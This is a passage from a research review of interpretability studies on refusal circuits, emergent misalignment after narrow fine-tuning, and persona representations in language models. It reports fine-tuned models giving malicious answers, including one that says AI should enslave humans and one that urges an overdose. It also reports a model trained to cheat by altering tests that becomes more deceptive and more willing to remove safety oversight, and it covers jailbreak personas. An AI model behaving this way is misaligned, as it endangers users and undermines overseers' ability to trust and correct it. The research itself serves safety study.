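If the query q and the key k are each a sum of feature contributions, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each. Some pairs raise the score and others lower it. Normally, a query feature for needing an answer interacts positively with the key feature for a correct answer. Goel and colleagues found a second interaction under harm pressure, in which a query feature they call "refuse and redirect" interacted negatively with key features for harm. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for randomly chosen pairs, while the same query feature barely interacted with the correct-answer feature. The refusal feature therefore lowers attention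 to whatever the model has marked as harmful, which can include the correct answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the normal interaction scores the correct option 4 and the incorrect option 1. On this account, the harm feature is active on the correct option, and its interaction with the refusal feature subtracts 4 from that option's score, leaving it at 0, below the incorrect option.

| Intervention | Correct option | Incorrect option | Result in Claude |
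|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 − 4 = 0 | 1 | 48.1% accuracy |
| Suppress the refusal feature | 4 | 1 | 93% accuracy |
| Activate the harm feature on the incorrect option | 0 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 81% accuracy |
| Suppress the harm feature on the correct option | 4 | 1 | No consistent recovery |

If the account is right, each of the three interventions should restore the correct answer, and two of them did. It is a strange prediction that making the wrong answer look harmful would produce the right one, so its success is strong evidence for the account. The researchers offer several possible reasons why the third intervention failed. Many layers may contribute to the assessment of harm, so suppressing one feature leaves others active. Part of the activation that their features do not capture also interacts with "refuse and redirect".

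This study explains more than finding a direction does, because it identifies what the refusal feature acts on and how that changes the answer. The same feature also interacts negatively with a feature for medical symptoms, and Claude often responds to symptoms by telling the user to see a doctor. The researchers saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and Claude offered a template for a legitimate one. One mechanism may therefore produce several ways of withholding help, which would count towards unification, but the researchers tested these examples less thoroughly. The base model answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements, and the researchers do not know whether later training created the mechanism or adapted an existing one.

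### Circuits in open models

Several groups looked for the components that connect recognition to refusal in openly available models. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of the attention and MLP blocks before a refusal direction account for most of its effect. The attention blocks contributed most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

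Weng and colleagues found a larger role for the MLPs, but used a different measure: how far each block's output shifts the model from words that begin an answer to words that begin a refusal. In chat models, the largest shifts came from MLPs near the end of the network. The two findings are compatible if attention builds the signal in the middle layers and later MLPs turn it into words.

Weng and colleagues tested the connection between recognising harm and refusing. While Gemma 4 12B processed a benign prompt, they replaced the outputs of several attention layers with those from a matched harmful prompt. The model then refused 58 of 100 benign prompts, up from 14. When they also restored a few later MLPs to their original outputs, refusals fell to 16. In three models, restoring later MLPs removed more of the shift towards refusal than restoring attention at the same layers did. But in Qwen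 3.5 9B, restoring the MLPs removed less than a fifth of the shift, and in Gemma, restoring a random set of later MLPs had almost as much effect as restoring the chosen ones.

The distinction between recognition and refusal also proved useful. Weng and colleagues built a system that measures both signals before the model answers, then decides whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. They averaged its error rates on jailbreaks, ordinary benign requests and benign requests that the models had wrongly refused. The average was 30% with both signals, 35% with only the refusal signal and 38% with only the recognition signal, so each signal contains information that the other lacks.

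In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for individual attention heads that start the process by swapping heads' activations between matched sensitive and ordinary prompts, using political topics in Qwen3 8B. The strongest of ten candidates was a head in layer 17. Disabling it weakened five of the six later heads tested, although it contributed less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal and ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution. The heads that start the process therefore need not be the ones that contribute most to the output.

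But no single head controls refusal on its own. Swapping the Qwen head's activation changed Frank's main measure by only about 1%. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the corresponding head left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left 8.

All these experiments change the model, so they leave open whether it uses the same components when left alone. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined this in Qwen 2.5 7B. They treated the model as a network of connections between components and divided it at layer 15, where they had found an effective refusal direction. On harmful prompts, the model's average refusal score (the log-odds measure that Arditi and colleagues used) was 4.9. Disabling 3,000 connections before layer 15 lowered it to −9.7. Restoring only the part of the activation that lies along the refusal direction,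 a single number at each prompt token, raised the score to 4.1.

Nearly all the effect of those connections on refusal therefore passed through the direction. This result was not inevitable. In a related test on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, changing the equivalent number accounted for less than a third of the difference in behaviour. However, the researchers had chosen the refusal connections for their role in rebuilding the direction, so the test could not find routes to refusal that avoid it. They also found that about 4% of connections after layer 15 carried most of the effect of steering. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that these may not be the connections that produce refusal when the model is not being steered.

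### Refusal over the course of an answer

A circuit traced at one token may also miss part of the process, because the model runs again for every token it writes. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its harmfulness directions were similar across languages but nearly at right angles to the change in activations that accompanied refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction once made refusal words more likely for a few layers, but the effect disappeared before the output. Adding it at every new token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with 4% of benign ones.

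Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model builds its refusal as it generates text. In six Qwen-family reasoning models, however, Weng and colleagues found that harmfulness remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs contributed little to refusal until the answer began, when their contribution rose sharply. Both findings could be right if the written reasoning carries the judgement of harm forward in a form that a measure based on refusal words does not detect. Nobody has yet tested this in a single model.

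### Where the trace breaks off

Failures are hardest to trace when they come from features that stay inactive. An attribution graph contains only active features, so it could not show why Claude's refusal features barely activated just after it wrote "BOMB". *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) searches for safety features that a prompt should have activated but did not. The search takes into account how well each feature matches the prompt, how strongly other parts of the model suppress it, and how much it matters for safety.

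The existing accounts also differ in their level of detail. Lindsey and colleagues can name many of the features that lead to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu identified 699 connections, out of 260,956, that are enough to rebuild the refusal signal after it is removed. This shows where the signal travels, but not what the model computes at each step.

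## What was found inside models that turned broadly misaligned after narrow training?

Unlike refusal, which developers deliberately train into models, emergent misalignment is unintended. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code, a model starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Explaining this requires understanding how a model generalises from its training, so a good explanation would improve our understanding of language models in general.

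### The discovery and its controls

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered by chance that narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned, and published the finding in early 2025. They fine-tuned two models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original never did. For example, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills.

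The 20% figure probably overstates how common such answers are. It comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for producing interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was only 6% on the 48 questions that the original team registered in advance.

The controls ruled out some simple explanations. A model fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. The model trained on insecure code also hadn't just lost its ability to refuse. It refused malicious requests much more often than a jailbroken model did, yet it did worse on several tests of misalignment. In another version of the training data, the assistant's insecure code stayed the same, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security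 class. The model trained on that version showed no misalignment on the tests either. The researchers suggested that supplying flawed code implies a malicious assistant when it is done without warning, but not when the user asked for it.

The result of that last control now looks less clear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated it with GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. Almost none of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 7.1% were when the researchers added wording that resembled the training requests, saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and had only legitimate purposes. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the added wording. Including a legitimate reason in the training requests may therefore confine the misalignment to certain contexts instead of preventing it, although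 GPT-4o showed very little of this.

### How widely does it occur?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first tested whether the effect was specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers, tested them on 44 prompts, and counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the eight areas made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

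The effect does not depend on undoing safety training. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became misaligned to a similar degree.

Broad misalignment also occurred under reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers in four areas. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the model could hardly have learned a malicious character in any detail from the scores alone. The researchers infer that the training drew on something already present in the model. The model also sometimes named a character in its written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

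Insecure code is a weaker trigger for misalignment than bad advice. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that the same kind of training also reduced alignment in GPT-4.1 and in a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

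### Comparing activations before and after

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after training. Their sparse autoencoder had 2.1 million latents, and they had trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran the 44 test prompts through the original model and through each fine-tuned one, averaged each latent's activation over all the tokens, and calculated

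Δᵢ = (mean activation of latent i after fine-tuning) − (mean activation before)

The researchers ranked the latents by their average increase in activation (Δ) across nine misaligned models. Because a latent's activation can rise for reasons unrelated to misalignment, they then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they searched for the greatest steering strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent, and they kept the ten most effective latents. Adding any of these made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

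The most effective latent ranked only tenth by Δ, so the researchers call it latent #10. Its rise also separated all the misaligned models in these experiments from all the aligned ones.

### What does latent #10 represent?

Wang and colleagues found that the web text that activated latent #10 most strongly was mostly quotations from morally dubious characters, such as two wartime pilots joking about the mansions they fired at. In chatbot conversations, the latent was most active on jailbreaks and on text that users had flagged as offensive. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with the latent, it gave answers typical of a comically evil character, including a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives when offered a single wish.

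They named it the "toxic persona" latent. The best evidence for the word "persona" comes from a comparison of jailbreak prompts. Some tell the model to play a character with no scruples, while others use a different pretext, such as historical research. In a random pair with one prompt of each kind, latent #10 is more active on the character prompt about 93% of the time. A latent that represented only harmful subjects should not distinguish the two kinds so well. However, prompts that describe an unscrupulous character in detail may also contain more offensive language, so the latent could partly reflect tone.

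Latent #10 is only part of the explanation. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, and they have different effects. Steering with a latent for satire made the model state more falsehoods. Steering with latent #10 did not, though it made the model recommend more illegal acts. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of active latents and its own pattern of misbehaviour, and no pattern matched the effect of a single latent. As with refusal, one direction can control misaligned behaviour even though several contribute to it.

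Some latents also became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The one that fell furthest is normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it seems to represent the usual helpful assistant. Raising its activity again brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models and left the answers coherent. Many of the latents that best restored alignment caused little misalignment when the researchers lowered them in the original model. Losing the assistant persona may therefore make a model more vulnerable to misalignment but not be enough to cause it.

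### Why would bad advice activate a character?

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so activating one helps the model match its new training examples. But the same character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model begins to as well.

The idea can be stated in terms of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a training answer of n tokens,

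loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log P(token | the text before it) over all n tokens

The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. Suppose the original model gives every token of a bad answer about brakes a probability of 0.2, and activating a malicious character raises this to 0.25. The loss per token falls from 1.61 to 1.39, although the model has learned nothing about brakes.

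Wang and colleagues tested this without fine-tuning by steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measuring the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. This result could easily have been different, so it is good evidence that activating the latent would help the model fit bad advice. It doesn't show that fine-tuning lowers the loss this way, and the researchers say the mechanism is unclear. Other explanations don't involve characters.

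The later study *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions, shared across unrelated subjects, that existed in a model before any misaligned fine-tuning. Adding them to the model before that fine-tuning made it broadly misaligned. The experiment did not determine whether pretraining or later training had created them.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved in this misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found a direction for misalignment in each. They then inserted one head's output at a time from each fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this shifted the activations along that direction. Of 368 candidate heads, three of the five that caused the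 largest shifts were the same in all three copies.

Restoring the original output of the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Restoring random heads from the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts. Some overlap is also unsurprising, since all three copies began as the same model. This work identifies some of the parts that write to the misalignment direction, but it does not explain what those heads respond to or how later layers turn the direction into malicious answers.

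### A possible early warning

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The activation of latent #10 had already risen substantially with 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that latent #10's warning, which comes before any bad behaviour, may not be a false alarm. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which made the prompts look more like the insecure code examples, misaligned answers rose to 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Latent #10 might therefore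 detect misalignment that the standard questions miss, but checking this would require measuring the latent's activation and that misalignment in the same models.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that cheat at programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests that check the code. The resulting model scored zero on the main misalignment questions, but latent #10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest answers. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety oversight. Latent #10 was therefore a correct sign of misalignment that the main questions had missed, but it did not explain all of the misbehaviour. One of the other tests checked whether the model made up answers when it lacked the tools to find them. Steering with latent #10 did not increase that behaviour, but it increased when they steered with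 a different latent, which is active in conversations where one character deceives another.

### Re-alignment

A small amount of good data can apparently reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, even though health advice is unrelated to code. They call this emergent re-alignment. The activation of latent #10 also fell, but it did not return to its original level after the training on health advice.

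Such a quick recovery would make sense if fine-tuning mainly changes which character the model plays, but later experiments suggest that it can also depend on the length of the training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Just 40 good examples seemed to re-align the model, and it then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

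Re-alignment can also be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model then passed the standard evaluation, but it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often when the prompt resembled its earlier training on code. The rate was below 1%, so the extra training helped.

### The same search in four open models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outside researchers could not repeat the OpenAI study on the same model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, which produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

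Vetter and colleagues also improved the comparison. Wang and colleagues had compared each fine-tuned model with the original, so a latent could become more active just because the model had been trained on a lot of text about health. Vetter and colleagues compared a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on good medical advice, which largely cancels out changes due to the subject.

Most of the 200 features that rose furthest had nothing obvious to do with alignment. But in every model, some of them responded to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation or role-play. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. The researchers read the descriptions of the features and picked about 30 per model that seemed relevant. They then steered the aligned models with each one. About a fifth of the features caused misalignment, and these were the strongest:

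| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers after steering | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 25% |

The 62% result shows that one feature can be enough to make a model malicious. The steered Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, although it sometimes called them hypothetical. Fine-tuning may not work through the same feature, since steering can push a feature much further than training does.

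Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model is a better test of whether the model depends on it. In Gemma 3, subtracting the jailbreak persona reduced misaligned answers from 35% to 5% after medical training, but only from 25% to 16% after legal training. Subtracting a feature that responds to talk of AI colonising the world instead brought the legal rate down to 9%. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment did not reliably reverse it. Different datasets probably make the same model misaligned through somewhat different features.

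A feature's description helped to predict what steering with it would do, but how far the feature had risen did not predict how well it would work. The researchers also steered with 50 random features per model from the same top 200. At the most effective strength that kept answers coherent, these caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen by description, even though most of the chosen features failed.

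### Tracing features to web pages

If these features existed before fine-tuning, the models presumably learned them from pretraining text. Vetter and colleagues tried to find out what kind of text. The developers have not published the data they used, so the researchers took one million web pages from an open collection, spread evenly across 24 topics. They ran each page through the model and calculated the average activation of each feature:

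Zᵢ(y) = (1/|y|) × the sum of feature i's activations over all tokens of page y

Here |y| is the number of tokens. Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 9 and 0 on one four-token page, and 4, 3, 4 and 5 on another. The averages are 2.25 and 4, so the second page ranks higher, although the first contains the highest single activation. Averaging favours pages that stay on the relevant subject throughout over pages that mention it once.

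The researchers examined the top 1,000 pages for each of 23 features that had caused misalignment. For some features, the pages contained descriptions of villains on fan sites, or accounts of domination and abuse. For sarcasm features, the pages covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone, and many were opinion pieces and blog posts.

This ranking shows what a feature responds to, not where it came from. A feature for French would be highly active on a French page written after the model was trained. Vetter and colleagues cannot tell whether any of their top pages were in the models' training data, or whether the models would have developed the features without such pages. To find out, they would have to add or remove the pages and repeat the pretraining, which they could not afford.

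The researchers tested whether fine-tuning on the pages causes misalignment. Training on a feature's top 1,000 pages increased that feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases. But when they turned pages for three of the features into questions and answers, keeping the human author's content and tone, the models trained on them did not become coherently misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers a third of the time.

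The researchers then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. These worked better, producing up to 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3 and few incoherent ones. With the same settings, questions and answers inspired by random pages produced 4.0%. So the subject of the pages matters, but so does something about the form or wording of model-written text. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that human-written data, including vulnerable code and wrong answers to maths problems, did not activate latent #10 much or cause the usual kind of misalignment.

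These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the persona account, in which any text that suits a malicious character should bring that character out. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, and that model-written answers do this more efficiently. They proposed this after seeing the results, and they have not yet separated the effects of the question-and-answer format and the wording.

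### What did the diagnosis predict?

Nobody used interpretability to predict emergent misalignment. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate possible experimental results, and the researchers found the actual ones highly surprising. Wang and colleagues describe explaining the behaviour as a relatively straightforward case because they already had the misaligned models and prompts that brought it out.

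The researchers checked how much the search depended on those prompts. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning examples, latent #10 came 58th and three sarcasm latents also made the top 100. An investigator who didn't know about the misalignment might have noticed them by reading through the list. But to show that the latents mattered, the researchers still needed questions that revealed the misbehaviour.

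The persona account then led to some successful predictions. The loss experiment is the clearest example because it used the original model, so it could have been run before any fine-tuning. The researchers could also distinguish bad datasets from good ones fairly accurately by the change in loss. The warning about the cheating model also counts as a successful prediction, since they had chosen latent #10 using other datasets.

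The account did not originally specify that misalignment could be confined to prompts resembling the training data, a pattern that Dubiński and colleagues now describe with the term "conditional personas". It also did not specify when misalignment would appear. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before they showed any misalignment, so stopping training early often avoided the problem. If activating a malicious character is an easy way to reduce the loss, we might expect it to happen sooner. The activation may start early inside the model, since *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that fine-tuning engages the shared directions from the first training step, but these studies used different models.

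The most demanding test so far is to predict which problems a dataset will cause in a model that nobody has fine-tuned yet. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 5,000 questions of this kind, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. One part of their forecasting system draws on the persona account. A language model reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes towards each kind of failure. They use the highest rating to estimate how broadly the data will corrupt the model, and it had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged.

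The researchers tested the full system on datasets and stronger models that they had held back. Given one case where a failure emerged and one where it did not, the system assigned the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Leading language models that simply read the data and made a forecast scored between 48% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The test measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. The system uses only the dataset ratings, past failure rates and the model's answers before fine-tuning, so it applies the idea of a persona without measuring any persona features.

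## Do models represent character as a set of personas?

The persona account of emergent misalignment depends on the more general claim that models represent many kinds of character and that training can move a model from one to another. If that is true, diagnosing this failure has revealed something about how models represent traits, and perhaps goals.

### The persona hypothesis

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out a hypothesis that they credit to several earlier writers. Under this hypothesis, a model learns to simulate many real people and fictional characters during pretraining because it has to predict text by and about them. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

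The hypothesis gives a rule for predicting the effect of a training example. Work out what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. A strict version treats each example as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(character | request, answer) is proportional to P(character) × P(answer | request, character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 98% probability to the character being a careful assistant and 2% to it being a malicious one. The careful assistant would write code with a security flaw 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. After one flawed answer, the two characters are about equally likely, since 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. After a second, the malicious one has a probability of 98%. But if the user asked for flawed code, both characters might supply it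 equally often, and the probabilities would not change. This fits the control in which a legitimate reason for the insecure code largely prevented misalignment. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence as a whole.

The rule also covers cases that don't involve malice. In one experiment they discuss, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to say that the United States has 38 states. Both behaviours make sense if the model has come to represent the Assistant as someone living in the nineteenth century. Few findings in applied interpretability apply this far beyond the problem that prompted them.

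An account this flexible can also be hard to refute. Claude Haiku 4.5 once reasoned that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself again. People rarely do this, so it looks like evidence against the hypothesis. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried and failed to simulate a coherent character. They may be right, but if failed simulation can explain any odd behaviour, behaviour alone cannot test the hypothesis.

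### Do separately trained models converge?

If fine-tuning on different bad examples activates the same malicious character, it should change a model's activations in similar ways. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted difference-in-means directions for misalignment from models fine-tuned on different datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

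The shared parts also have similar effects. Haseeb and Tahir found three attention heads shared by the medical, financial and sports versions of one small Qwen model. When they replaced those heads' outputs in one version with the outputs from another, the replacements restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of the effect that the model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

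These datasets also share a format, in which a user asks for advice and receives bad advice. Li and colleagues therefore compared directions across formats. They included a dataset that also causes misalignment, in which the assistant says it has unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They then rewrote some of the conversations as programming exercises with the same content.

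| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

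An ablation experiment showed even more clearly that no single direction for misalignment exists across all datasets, even within one model. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a model has a single malicious character that fine-tuning brings out. A model could still have several, as we would expect from the different mixtures of latents that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. But a hypothesis that allows several characters makes weaker predictions unless it also specifies which data activates each one.

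### Vectors for individual traits

Emergent misalignment concerns only bad character. To find out whether other traits have directions too, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. They start with a plain-language description of a trait, use it to write contrasting instructions, such as to be evil and to be harmless, and collect the model's answers under each. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The researchers then apply difference-in-means to the remaining answers to get the persona vector.

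Marks and colleagues report that the method found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and that adding a vector produced the corresponding behaviour. Instructions, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning all moved activations along the same vectors. This matters for the hypothesis because it links a character a user requests to one that training produces by accident. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes later work that built ten vectors, two for each of the five dimensions in a standard model of human personality, and combined them by simple arithmetic.

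Researchers have also used persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning and to filter out unsafe training data. Filtering only makes sense if the vectors help predict which traits the data will produce. But even if a vector predicts a trait, the model may have other ways to represent it. When Chen's group penalised movement along a trait's direction during training, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

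The vectors appear very early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 versions of OLMo-3 7B saved during pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do in different situations. They could extract a working vector for evil after 0.22% of pretraining. It may have existed sooner, but the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The vector for humour took far longer to emerge, and humour was still barely controllable by the end of pretraining.

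Vectors from these early versions could also steer the finished chat model, although the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final base model's vectors. Later training changed how strongly the model responded to the early vectors but did not replace them. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, except that most of its early vectors for evil barely affected the finished chat model.

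This supports the part of the hypothesis about pretraining, at least for traits. There is also some evidence that the content of pretraining text affects how the assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to that text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

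Moskvoretskii and colleagues point out that researchers use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character", and that their own study concerns only traits. A model could have a direction for evil whether it stores whole characters or only a few adjustable traits.

### The Assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how characters are arranged, by studying whole characters without starting from a particular failure. The researchers instructed three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and hive. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role to questions such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. The researchers kept the answers that expressed the role and averaged the models' activations for those answers to get role vectors.

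They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, although each activation contains thousands of numbers. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The models' default Assistant lay close to the consultants and reviewers. Further directions were harder to interpret and differed more between models.

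Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors. Steering along this axis changed how fully a model took on a role. For example, they told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba, but when steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

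The axis is also useful for safety. Prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful character succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. In two of the models, the researchers kept activations from falling below a typical level along the axis, which cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of ability.

Something like the axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. When the researchers added it to two base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. That training may therefore have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters.

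These results make the word "set" in the persona hypothesis somewhat misleading. If a few directions describe most of the differences among hundreds of roles, a character is better understood as a position in a continuous space than as an item in a collection. The same directions account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations, so most of that variation must reflect other things, probably including the subject and grammar of the answer.

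### A subspace that exists before the misalignment

All the misalignment directions discussed so far came from models that were already misaligned, so fine-tuning could have created them. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting directions from Qwen 2.5 14B before any misaligned fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in activations over the answer's words therefore came from the description of the speaker.

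Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and summarised the differences in each subject with four directions, which span a subspace containing every mixture of them. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style, found in the same way, overlapped even more, but about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

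The main experiments tested whether misalignment depends on the persona subspace:

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it throughout misaligned fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0% | 27.5% remain misaligned |
| Add it to the original model | Misaligned answers rise from 0% to 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Remove it after fine-tuning | About 36% of the misalignment disappears | Almost no change |

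This is the best evidence so far that narrow training uses something the model already represents. Nadaf also fixed the subspace before testing it, which made the prediction risky. But removing the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data. The model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless adviser, in which case it had nothing to generalise. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions, but the model may use it much less. The study also covers only one model, which had already been trained as an assistant.

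### Does the ability to represent characters break down?

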